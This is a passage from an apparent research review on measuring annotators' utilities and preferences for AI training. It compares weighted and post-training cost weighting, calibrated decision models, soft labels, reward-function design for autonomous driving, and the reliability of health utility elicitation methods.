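Economists' standard reply is that people who choose inconsistently can still have stable preferences. Random-utility theory treats each choice as the result of stable values plus random error, and developers rely on the same idea to infer utilities from comparisons. On this view, someone who picks A 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for A.

This reply works well when an annotator has a lasting view but different considerations come to mind on different days. If safety decides the choice three times in four and tone decides it once, the 75% fairly summarizes how the person judges the answers. The reply works even better when one answer is clearly superior. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual approach is reasonable when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, have stable attitudes and face a fair question. They also suggest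 using items that obviously differ in quality to measure how much attentive annotators normally vary.

The reply also weakens part of Converse's argument. If everyone had a fixed leaning and made an independent error at each interview, answers from the first interview would still predict those from the third as well as answers from the second did. Converse's stronger evidence is that people who cared about an issue gave far more stable answers. This fits random-utility theory if everyone else's errors are much larger, but a preference that is tiny compared with its error is barely more useful to a developer than no preference.

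The bigger difficulty is that very different groups can produce the same 75%. The table shows three, assuming that each person's replies are independent.

| Group of annotators | Choose A | Give the same reply when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it 75% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half always choose A and half guess | 75% | 75% |
| Three quarters always choose A and one quarter always choose B | 75% | 100% |

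The Bradley-Terry formula puts A about 1.1 points ahead in all three cases, but this gap measures the strength of a typical person's preference only in the first. In the second it reflects how many people know enough to judge, and in the third how many hold each view. A developer can tell the three cases apart by asking the same people again, but not from a single judgment per person.

Random-utility theory also requires errors to cancel out. They nearly did for the two versions of the app question, but not for the reactor question, where most of the change was in one direction.

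Guessing can do more harm to utilities than to comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators know that "I don't know" is worth 0.9 of a correct answer about warfarin, and the rest pick random numbers between 0 and 1. Their average will be about 0.7, so a model that is 80% sure will answer when it should abstain. If the same annotators compared the safe answer with the dangerous one, with half still guessing, they would choose the safe answer 75% of the time. The median utility would be 0.9, but it would drop below that if guessers made up more than about 56% of the group.

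## The case for keeping utilities out of the training data

If many annotators have no settled utility to report, developers could stop asking them for one. On this view, annotators report only what they believe is true, the model learns from their reports to give calibrated probabilities, and whoever is responsible for a decision adds the utilities afterwards.

For the warfarin question, pharmacists would say whether ibuprofen is safe, and a model would learn to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. A health service could then set the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, while the maker of a trivia app could set the threshold at 20%. Both could use the same model, and either could change its threshold later without retraining. Developers could also find errors in the annotators' factual reports by checking them against a reference book or a patient's later diagnosis.

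Economists have added a stronger argument: putting utilities into training can make a model worse even when the utilities are correct.

### Choosing and learning

If a model misreads a chest X-ray, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, but a missed case of pneumonia may be fatal. Suppose a hospital judges the missed case 99 times as bad. Developers often build such a judgment into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, in this case by making errors on pneumonia scans count 99 times as much.

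Autor and colleagues argue that the model must learn how likely each scan is to show pneumonia and then choose what to report given that likelihood. The weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn.

The usual loss for a scan is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On average this is lowest when the model reports the probabilities its evidence supports. With weights, the loss becomes −*w* ln *p*, and the best report for an answer *y* is:

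reported probability of *y* = *w*(*y*) × *q*(*y*) / (sum of *w* × *q* over all possible answers)

Here *q* is the probability that the evidence supports and *w* is the weight. For a scan with a 10% chance of pneumonia, the best report is 99 × 0.1 / (99 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or 92%.

| Chance of pneumonia | Best report, equal weights | Best report, weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
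| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

The inflated reports lead to the right choice because they pass 50% exactly when the real chance passes 1%, where the two risks balance. But training on them gives a model little reward for distinguishing a scan with a 10% chance from one with a 90% chance.

Suppose half of all scans show pneumonia, and a model could learn to sort them into one group with a 10% chance of pneumonia and another with a 90% chance. With equal weights, sorting cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If pneumonia scans instead have a weight of 1.98 and the others 0.02, a 50% guess still gives a loss of 0.69, but the model can cut this to 0.056 by reporting 99% for every scan. Sorting the scans then lowers the loss only to 0.039, a reduction about 21 times smaller than with equal weights. Autor and colleagues doubt that larger weights would fix this, because developers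 would have to shrink the training steps to compensate.

A defender of weights could reply that the model is right to ignore the difference between a 10% scan and a 90% scan, because at 99 to 1 a doctor should act on both and needs the model to tell a 0.5% scan from a 2% one. Weighted training does give the model a stronger incentive to learn at such extreme probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that it could work best where the early learning is very easy. However, models learn in small steps, and a model with little incentive to find the obvious differences between scans may never learn the subtle ones. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

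### Applying the weights after training

Developers can train with equal weights and then apply the same formula to the model's probabilities. If the model gives a scan a 2% chance of pneumonia, the formula raises this to 67%, and the system reports pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues compared the two procedures on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. In most tests they gave one category 99 times the weight of any other, and they trained each version five times. The table shows the average weighted loss (lower is better) and the average utility of the final classifications (higher is better).

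| Category given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Each X-ray category, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
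| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower loss in all seven tests than using them during training, even though the models trained with the weights were trained to reduce exactly that loss. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied afterwards beat the best run with weights in training. The effect on decisions was smaller. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia, barely changed for cats and did not change for two of the lung and heart conditions.

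The weights still had to be applied at some stage, because a model trained with equal weights and left uncorrected did significantly worse on the weighted loss than one trained with the weights. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that accounting for costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are introduced.

These experiments are good evidence that correct utilities don't always improve training. However, they cover only image classification, and the researchers chose the ratio of 99 to 1, so the utilities contain no error. Unlike Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, they also don't test a model that has to write.

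### When separation is best

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which applying preferences after training is at least as good for every user as applying them during training, whatever their costs.

The proof treats training as a choice of how widely to spread the predictions. A model that has learned nothing predicts the average rate of pneumonia for every scan, while one that has learned a lot predicts probabilities near 0 for some scans and near 1 for others. Extra spread never hurts someone who makes the best decision at each probability, since they can ignore detail they don't need. So if weighting pulls the predictions closer together, no user can gain from it.

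Suppose a missed case does 3 units of harm and a needless treatment does 7, so treatment is worthwhile above a 70% chance of disease. An unweighted model gives half the patients an 80% chance and half a 20% chance. The doctor treats the first half, and the average harm is 1.0 per patient. If weighted training instead produces groups with 65% and 35% chances, the doctor's best choice is to treat nobody, and the average harm rises to 1.5. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the model hasn't learned to separate the patients as well.

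The result depends on four conditions:

- The outcome has two possible values, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Gans extends the result only partly to more.
- Building in preferences reduces the training reward for informative predictions, and reduces it most for the most informative ones.
- One of the two models is more informative than the other overall. This fails if, say, one is almost certain about a few scans and the other is fairly confident about many.
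- Users can apply the best decision rule at no cost.

Gans shows that for weighted log loss, the second condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 satisfy it, but weights of 99 and 1 do not, although both pairs express the same preference. The larger weights raise the reward for learning relative to whatever limits it, such as a penalty on complexity. With the weights of 1.98 and 0.02 from the earlier example, the condition fails for probabilities below 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee Autor and colleagues' results, and the evidence for them has to come from their experiments.

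The fourth condition often fails when people read the probabilities. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists received well-calibrated predictions from an AI system, yet often overrode confident ones with their own less accurate judgments. The researchers recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Gans models this by assuming that a more informative prediction takes more effort to use. Weighted training is then better if the effort it saves outweighs the information it loses.

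This exception assumes that nobody can simplify the model's output after training. But a developer could train with equal weights, then have software apply the hospital's threshold and show the radiologist only "treat" or "don't treat". That would save the same effort without losing information during training.

### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies and research groups have released models built for this division of labour. The first was TypeSafe AI's Jev. A user describes a situation, asks a question and lists the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each instead of writing text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), contrasts this with chatbots, which developers train to produce replies that people prefer. TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

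Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, counted at least fifteen open systems with designs similar to Jev's in papers from the first nine days after its release. In October, Smith (2026) reported on Microsoft's rival to Jev in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. TypeSafe has not published its full training recipe, according to *UniJev* (2026). However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an open system, OpenJev-RLCD, that reproduces the three stages of training with public data and code.

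A health service could give Jev the warfarin question with the options "safe" and "not safe", then apply its own costs to the probabilities. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. On questions where Jev picked one option from a list, its stated probability differed from its accuracy by an average of only 2.8 percentage points. Its confidence was also useful for deciding when to abstain. Jev was right on 79.7% of customers' banking queries overall, and on 96.3% of the half where it was most confident.

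Jev's probabilities were less reliable for yes-or-no questions. When Deußer and colleagues asked it many such questions about the same text, it gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but "yes" was correct only 4% of the time. One of these tasks was to find unfair clauses in terms of service. The researchers first counted a clause as unfair if Jev gave it a probability of at least 50%, then used 1,000 labelled examples to choose better thresholds. Jev's score, which penalises both missed clauses and false alarms, rose from 0.50 to 0.75. A user who calculated thresholds from utilities alone would probably have flagged far too many clauses, so even a model sold as calibrated may need labels from the user's own task before anyone can apply utilities to its probabilities.

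Another problem arises when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Tang and Zheng report that Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01 and that researchers never saw a zero in 2.4 million answers. If a missed case were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case would be 0.1%. The lowest probability Jev appears to return is 1%, so it would flag every case.

Separation doesn't require a special model, either. Deußer and colleagues read option probabilities directly from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and found that its average calibration error across 33 datasets was almost the same as Jev's (7.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4). Tang and Zheng also found no evidence that the new format itself improves accuracy. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and price.

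### Probabilities from annotators

Annotators can express doubt with soft labels but not with single labels. If every annotator thinks a blurry photograph is 51% likely to show a frog and 49% likely to show a bird, they will all label it "frog", and the pooled labels will look unanimous.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* describes an early attempt to record that doubt. The researchers asked 248 people about 1,000 CIFAR photographs, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. For each photograph, they named the most likely category and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any that were definitely wrong. If someone put 70% on "truck" and 20% on "automobile", the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the categories the person had not ruled out.

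About six people judged each photograph. Models trained on their answers performed almost as well as models trained on single labels from about 51 people per photograph. The two scored 1.37 and 1.33 respectively on a measure of prediction error, compared with 2.03 for models trained on one definite label per photograph. But each answer took much longer to give, so the saving in time and money was smaller than the reduction in the number of people.

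It is also unclear whose uncertainty these numbers measure. Participants were instructed to consider how 100 other online workers might respond. An annotator who is sure a photograph shows a frog, but expects 30 of those workers to say "bird", could reasonably enter either 100% or 70%.

More recent work gets probabilities from ordinary labels by changing how the model is rewarded. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding a model only for correct answers pushes it towards certainty. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time. A model that gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one scores highest by always giving that answer, so training pushes the answer's probability towards 100%. The Brier score penalises the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, so the model would average 0.58 by stating 70% and only 0.40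 by stating 100%. Scores that are highest on average only for the true probability are called strictly proper.

Gao and colleagues trained four small language models with the Brier score, applied to each model's probabilities after it had reasoned about a question. They compared these models with ones rewarded for correct answers. With the best possible threshold for abstaining, the Brier-trained models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions on a general knowledge test while keeping errors to 20%. On tasks that involved checking answers to maths problems, better decisions about when to abstain sometimes came with lower overall accuracy.

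They also used the method on a dataset in which 100 annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another. At each step, the model saw one annotator's label, drawn at random. Because the Brier score is proper, the model's best strategy was to state the share of annotators who chose each label, so no annotator had to report a probability.

The share of annotators who choose a label is not always the probability that the label is true. If 40% of annotators wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a model trained on their labels will learn to give "safe" a probability of 40%, however many annotators the developer hires. Its probabilities would be calibrated to the annotators' opinions but not to the risk of bleeding. For factual questions, a few labels from pharmacists or medical records would be more useful than many from people who don't know the answer.

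### Open-ended answers

Keeping utilities out of the training data suits tasks that have a true answer and a fixed list of options. A scan either shows pneumonia or it doesn't, so a model can estimate the probability and a hospital can decide how bad each kind of error would be. But if someone asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis to a frightened parent, there is no list of possible replies and no later event that shows which was correct. An annotator who judges a reply is judging how good it is, so taking utilities out of the data would leave nothing to train on.

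Decision models reflect this limit. Jev can place a text on a scale, and Deußer and colleagues compared its ratings with people's. The correlation was 0.89 for how similar two sentences were and 0.84 for how offensive a text was, but only 0.40 for how helpful a chatbot's answer was and 0.37 for how correct it was. Qwen's correlations for helpfulness and correctness were also weak, at 0.43 and 0.37.

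Open-ended judgments can still be partly separated into facts and utilities. In HealthBench, whether a reply warns about bleeding is close to a factual question, and the 10 points for the warning are a utility. A developer could train a model to predict whether each criterion is met and let a health service set the points later. But physicians would still have to choose the criteria, and a quality such as tact is hard to reduce to facts.

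A developer could apply utilities to a chatbot by generating several replies and selecting one according to the user's priorities, but someone must first train the model to write good replies. Gans treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a case of building preferences into training, and finds that it helps when the objective is stable and matches what users want. When users' objectives vary, the same training makes the model less able to serve objectives other than the one it learned.

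### Experts who set the costs

Keeping utilities out of the training data reduces how many of them people have to state. A hospital needs one ratio for pneumonia, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's method needs an amount for every pair of answers in the training data. A general chatbot would need many more ratios than the hospital, because mistakes on some questions do much more harm than mistakes on others, as UtilityBench's penalties illustrate. The people who set these ratios may also be no better at it than annotators.

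Developers who train a self-driving car by reinforcement learning write a reward function that adds points for progress and subtracts them for events such as collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) analysed nine published reward functions and found that under seven of them, a car that crashed halfway to its destination would score higher than one that stayed parked.

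Knox and colleagues used the logic of the standard gamble to measure how much risk each function allowed. They calculated the chance of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked would have equal value. Suppose a function gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a completed 10-kilometre trip and −40 for a crash halfway. The two are equal at an 80% chance of success, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. That means four completed trips for every crash, or an average of one crash every 45 kilometres.

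Even the most cautious of the nine functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but the difference is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were well off.

The small crash penalties partly reflect what made training work, so they don't show that the researchers cared so little about crashes. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A large crash penalty can teach an unskilled car never to move, which gives developers a practical reason to keep the penalty small. This supports keeping utilities out of training, since a utility applied afterwards doesn't also have to help the model learn.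 Knox and colleagues recommend a similar separation within reinforcement learning, in which developers write down the true reward separately from any temporary rewards that speed up learning.

Even so, the teams published these functions without noticing or discussing what they implied about safety. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that developers still set collision penalties by hand, and that no safety standard defines safety in a way they could use to set them.

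Knox and colleagues' check works on any stated cost, because it turns the number into a choice, and people can recognise when a choice is absurd. A hospital that rates a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient is agreeing to treat up to 99 healthy patients to catch one case, and its doctors can say whether they would do that.

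## Do people give the same utility twice, and by different methods?

A hospital's doctors might accept a ratio of 99 to 1 today and reject it next month. If utilities change that easily, developers gain little from using them, either during training or afterwards. Health researchers have tested the stability of utilities for half a century by questioning the same people again, checking whether worse illnesses get lower values, and comparing elicitation methods. Similar tests of annotators are much rarer.

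### Asking again

Researchers usually summarise a repeat test with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in replies that comes from lasting differences, such as one illness being worse than another, rather than from chance changes between the two occasions. It is 1 if everyone gives the same number twice and 0 if the first reply doesn't help predict the second.

The table below gives results from five health studies. O'Connor and colleagues (1985) repeated their questions within a week. O'Brien and Viramontes (1994) and Gabriel and colleagues (1994) repeated theirs after four weeks. Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1996) did so after ten weeks, as part of a large British survey, and Torrance (1976) did so after a year.

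| Study | Time between tests | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and colleagues | Up to a week | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| O'Brien and Viramontes | Four weeks | 0.82 | not tested | 0.62 |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Four weeks | not tested | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Dolan, Gudex and colleagues | Ten weeks | not tested | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Torrance | One year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

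No method is clearly the most reliable. After four weeks, the rating scale did worse than the standard gamble in one study and much better than the time trade-off in another. All three methods scored lowest after a year, although some people may have changed their minds by then. Gabriel and colleagues also reported an ordinary correlation, which would stay at 1 even if everyone's second value were 0.2 higher than the first.

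How an interviewer presents a question can matter more than which method they use. In a separate study of 335 members of the public, Dolan and colleagues used the standard gamble and the time trade-off, each with and without physical props, and repeated the questions after 6 to 16 weeks. With props, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.83 for the time trade-off and 0.63 for the gamble. Without props, the gamble had the higher correlation, at 0.74 compared with 0.55 for the time trade-off.

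Reliability can also depend on who answers. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, people valued the outcomes of childbirth twice, 3 to 16 days apart. Ratings were similarly reliable in every group. Time trade-offs were less reliable overall, and their reliability varied widely between groups.

Averages are much more stable than individual replies. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a set of standard gambles after three to four weeks. The average utility changed by less than 0.01, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.667, and six people changed their minds about which health state was the worst.

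*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* found a sharper contrast between individual and group reliability. The method estimates how much utility each person would lose from each of 36 health problems. When people repeated the survey, individual agreement was poor for 23 of the problems and moderate for 12. Yet the group's mean loss for each problem changed by an average of only 0.004, compared with a typical loss of 0.08.

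Developers who want one threshold for a whole population can benefit from this stability because they can average many replies. Whitfill and Slocum could not do this, since only one annotator valued each pair in their training data. A reward model can still average errors across similar pairs, but each amount it is trained on contains one person's full error on one occasion.

### How far off a single reply can be

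A reliability of 0.73, the ten-week figure for the time trade-off, sounds respectable, but it leaves a wide margin of error for one person. Suppose people's utilities for an illness have a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance error in a single reply then has a standard deviation of:

0.2 × √(1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.10

Both replies contain such an error, so the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of people will change their answer by more than 0.15.

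An annotator with the same margin of error might value "I don't know" on the warfarin question at 0.85 now and 0.70 in ten weeks. The equivalent penalty for a mistake would fall from 5.7 points to 2.3.

Reliability also depends on how much the items differ in value. With a chance error of 0.10, the intraclass correlation is 0.89 when the values have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.31 when it is 0.12. People will therefore look more reliable on a test that mixes mild headaches with terminal cancer than on one that compares several kinds of headache. Similarly, annotators will look more reliable when they value a mix of excellent and terrible answers than when they judge two good ones.

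High reliability doesn't guarantee that the numbers measure what researchers want them to measure. In *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off*, Buitinga, Braakman-Jansen and colleagues (2012) studied 30 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Their computer version of the time trade-off had an intraclass correlation of 0.88 in earlier work. But patients' utilities for their own health barely correlated with their pain, general health or ability to function, with absolute correlations between 0.05 and 0.26.

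About a third of the patients would not give up any time for perfect health, so their utility was 1 however ill they were. Of the eight who refused on the computer, six also refused in an interview two weeks earlier or later. Such refusals are easy to repeat, which raises reliability. When Buitinga and colleagues left out the people who refused, the correlation between computer utilities and pain strengthened from −0.26 to −0.47.

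These patients may have had good reasons to refuse. The researchers point out that someone in pain may still want to see their grandchildren grow up. In that case the refusal reflects a real preference about length of life, but it is a poor measure of how bad arthritis is.

### Valuing a worse state above a better one

Researchers can check for some mistakes without a second interview by looking for cases where a person gave a higher utility to the plainly worse of two health descriptions.

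In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017) recruited 407 people on the street in South Korea and asked them to value descriptions of liver disease. The researchers sorted eight descriptions into three levels of severity, with chronic hepatitis in the mildest, cirrhosis and treatable cancers in the middle, and cancer that doctors could only palliate in the worst. They counted a person as inconsistent if the person gave any disease a higher utility than one from a milder level, but they accepted ties.

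By this standard, 84 people (21%) were inconsistent on the rating scale and 125 (31%) on the standard gamble. Ock and colleagues concluded that the public finds gambles harder to understand. However, participants valued five diseases by gamble and four on the rating scale, so the gamble gave them about two-thirds more chances to contradict themselves. Allowing for this, they put roughly 13% of pairs in the wrong order with the gamble and 9% with the rating scale.

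A minority of people made most of the errors with the gamble. Fifty people contradicted themselves at least four times, compared with five on the rating scale. The inconsistent group's average gamble utilities were nearly the same for every disease, from 0.50 to 0.57, whereas the consistent group's ranged from 0.85 for the mildest to 0.40 for the worst. The search began at a 50% chance of success, so many of the inconsistent people may have stopped near the start. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because selecting people who reversed the order of the diseases also flattens their averages.

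The ratings in the large British survey look less consistent if researchers count people with errors instead of pairs with errors. Gudex and colleagues reported that about 43% of the 3,395 respondents made at least one logical error on the rating scale. But respondents made only 2.5% of the possible errors, and the median values were all in a sensible order. A person who values many things will probably contradict themselves somewhere, even if nearly all their individual judgments are sound.

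*One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* tested the time trade-off in England and the Netherlands. People put 9.4% of such pairs in the wrong order, and 24 people, less than 4% of the sample, made all of these errors. Errors this concentrated suggest that a few people misunderstood the task, while errors spread over many people, as in the British survey, look more like ordinary slips.

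A logical check can also miss people who are not making the requested judgment. In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, Cameron, Matthews and colleagues (2024) asked 51 patients to value lighter and heavier treatment routines using time trade-offs. Seventeen failed the check by valuing a heavier routine above a lighter one. Eleven others could not have failed it, because they gave up the same amount of time for every routine or no time at all. So 17 of the 40 people who distinguished between the routines failed.

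Some of these reversals were probably small. An extra daily physiotherapy session lowered the average utility by about 0.03, while the smallest step the interview allowed was one year in 20, or 0.05. A patient who was unsure by one step could easily reverse the order.

The patients had some idea of how reliable their answers were. Among those who had been inconsistent, 41% (seven people) thought they would answer differently if they repeated the task, compared with 12% (four people) of the others. These numbers are small, but they suggest that asking annotators how sure they are of a utility could help identify unreliable answers.

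Consistency was much worse when people worked alone. *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L* used the same time trade-off design with 501 people online and 1,134 people with an interviewer. The health description with extreme problems in every area should have received the lowest value. Online, 41.3% of people gave another description an equal or lower value, compared with 12.2% in interviews. Online respondents also finished 15.8% of tasks within three choices, compared with 3.7% in interviews. Annotators usually work without an interviewer, so the online result is probably the better guide to what developers would get.

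### Different methods give different numbers

If people have a settled utility, different methods should give the same answer. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles containing 993 utilities. They found that the rating scale strongly tended to give the lowest values and the standard gamble the highest, with the time trade-off in between. The table gives values for angina, chest pain caused by heart disease, from a study of 60 healthy volunteers.

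| Severity of angina | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Severe | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

These gaps would matter in practice to an AI developer. If 0.72, 0.83 and 0.90 were utilities for "I don't know", the equivalent penalties for a mistake would be about 2.5, 5 and 9 points.

Changing the zero or unit of a scale cannot reconcile the methods either, because it leaves the ratios between differences unchanged. An improvement from severe to moderate angina is worth about 1.3 times as much as one from moderate angina to full health on the rating scale, but twice as much with the standard gamble. The methods therefore rank the conditions in the same order but give different relative sizes for the differences between them, which is the information that utilities are supposed to add.

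The usual order has exceptions. Among kidney transplant patients, Morimoto and Fukui found average utilities of 0.80 from rating scales, 0.72 from time trade-offs and 0.57 from gambles. But those averages combine studies of different patients, so they are weaker evidence than results from asking the same people by several methods.

Kontodimopoulos and Niakas (2006), in *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits*, surveyed 504 Greek dialysis patients. The patients' average utility for their own health was 0.73 by time trade-off and 0.91 by standard gamble. Part of this gap could come from the design, because the researchers assumed that every patient would live to 80 instead of asking when they expected to die. The 0.18 gap is still about twenty times the change in the Lebanese group's average when they repeated the same gambles. Averaging more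 people reduces chance errors, but it can't remove a difference between methods.

The two sets of utilities were still strongly correlated, meaning patients who gave a high value by one method tended to give a high value by the other. Someone who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem.

Kontodimopoulos and Niakas also asked what patients would pay for a kidney transplant. As one would expect, patients who gave their current health a lower utility tended to offer more, but about 40% would pay nothing. The amounts varied with sex, education and employment, whereas the utilities from the other two methods differed significantly only with age. The amount people offer therefore reflects their circumstances more than those utilities do, which matters for Whitfill and Slocum's approach.

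Two methods can also agree on average but disagree about individuals. Cameron and colleagues measured patients' current health by time trade-off and with a standard questionnaire scored using the general public's values. The averages were almost identical, at 0.82 and 0.81, but agreement for individual patients was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because a patient may not share the public's view of their condition.

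Economists have found a similar problem with attitudes to risk. Loomes and McKenzie (1989) reviewed evidence that the same person can avoid risk in some choices and seek it in others, so no single number describes their attitude. These attitudes are probably one reason standard gambles give high values.

Researchers can't tell which method is right from the numbers alone, but they can ask the people who gave them. Robinson and colleagues (1997) interviewed 43 participants from a large valuation study, who indicated that their time trade-off values reflected their preferences better than their ratings did. They had also considered more when making trade-offs, including what they would be giving up. This supports methods that ask people to make a sacrifice, although people may also trust an answer more because they worked harder on it.

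### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

The closest equivalent in AI annotation is a test of whether one person's ratings match their comparisons. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. Its 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, rated each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same people chose the better answer in each pair and said whether it was a little or much better.

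An annotator who rates one answer 4 and another 2 has implicitly preferred the first. These preferences matched the annotator's direct comparison of the same answers 60% of the time. In 12% of cases, the annotator preferred one answer by rating and the other by comparison. In the remaining 28%, the annotator gave a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

The 12% are the clearest contradictions. Many of the ties could come from the coarse scale, because an annotator may rate two answers 4 and still slightly prefer one.

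Dsouza and Kovatchev also calculated weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 at perfect agreement. Between the same person's ratings and comparisons, kappa was 0.50 when only the choice of better answer counted and 0.54 when the size of the preference also counted. So including size did not make annotators look less consistent. The study also found low agreement on size between people and small language models, but that does not measure whether people agree with themselves.

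Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings. When two people judged the same material, weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included the size of the preference. This counts against Christiano and colleagues' belief, based on work with simulated robots, that comparisons are easier to give consistently. However, the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, and clearer instructions might have helped one format more than the other.

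Specialists comparing answers in their own field don't agree closely either. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians made 1,156 comparisons between AI answers, mostly to questions that other physicians had asked at work. They used a five-point scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed between 74% and 77% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, completeness, clinical usefulness and the quality of sources, and 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer.

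In the pooled comparisons, one of the four AI systems still came out ahead on all five measures. Many noisy judgments can rank a few systems, but developers training a reward model have far fewer judgments for each answer.

### How many clinicians would a developer need?

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on ratings. Six senior British diabetes specialists rated 288 answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. An AI system had written half of the answers and the specialists had written the other half. Three specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing who had written it, and nobody rated their own work.

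The intraclass correlation here measures how well one clinician's rating reflects differences that other clinicians would also see between answers. It was 0.087 for clinical accuracy and 0.324 for both empathy and actionability (how clear and practical the suggested next steps were).

Averaging several clinicians improves these figures. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

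Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. For accuracy, three clinicians should reach 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087), or about 0.22, which matches what Guo and colleagues found. Turning the formula round gives the number needed for any target, *R*:

*k* = *R* × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × (1 − *R*))

With a target of 0.8, this simplifies to 4 × (1 − *r*) / *r*. For accuracy, it gives 4 × 0.913 / 0.087, so a developer would need 42 clinicians. For empathy, it gives 4 × 0.676 / 0.324, or 8.3, so a developer would need nine.

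| Quality | One clinician | Average of three | Clinicians needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Following guidelines | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 15 |
| Personalisation | 0.219 | 0.457 | 15 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |

The figure of 42 is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to a range from 22 to more than 560 clinicians. For actionability, the range is only 6 to 13 clinicians.

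Specialists agreed more about empathy than about accuracy. One likely reason is that the answers differed less in accuracy. The AI system's average score was 0.56 points higher than the clinicians' for accuracy and 1.06 points higher for empathy. If most answers deserve about the same score, the intraclass correlation can be low even when raters hold similar views.

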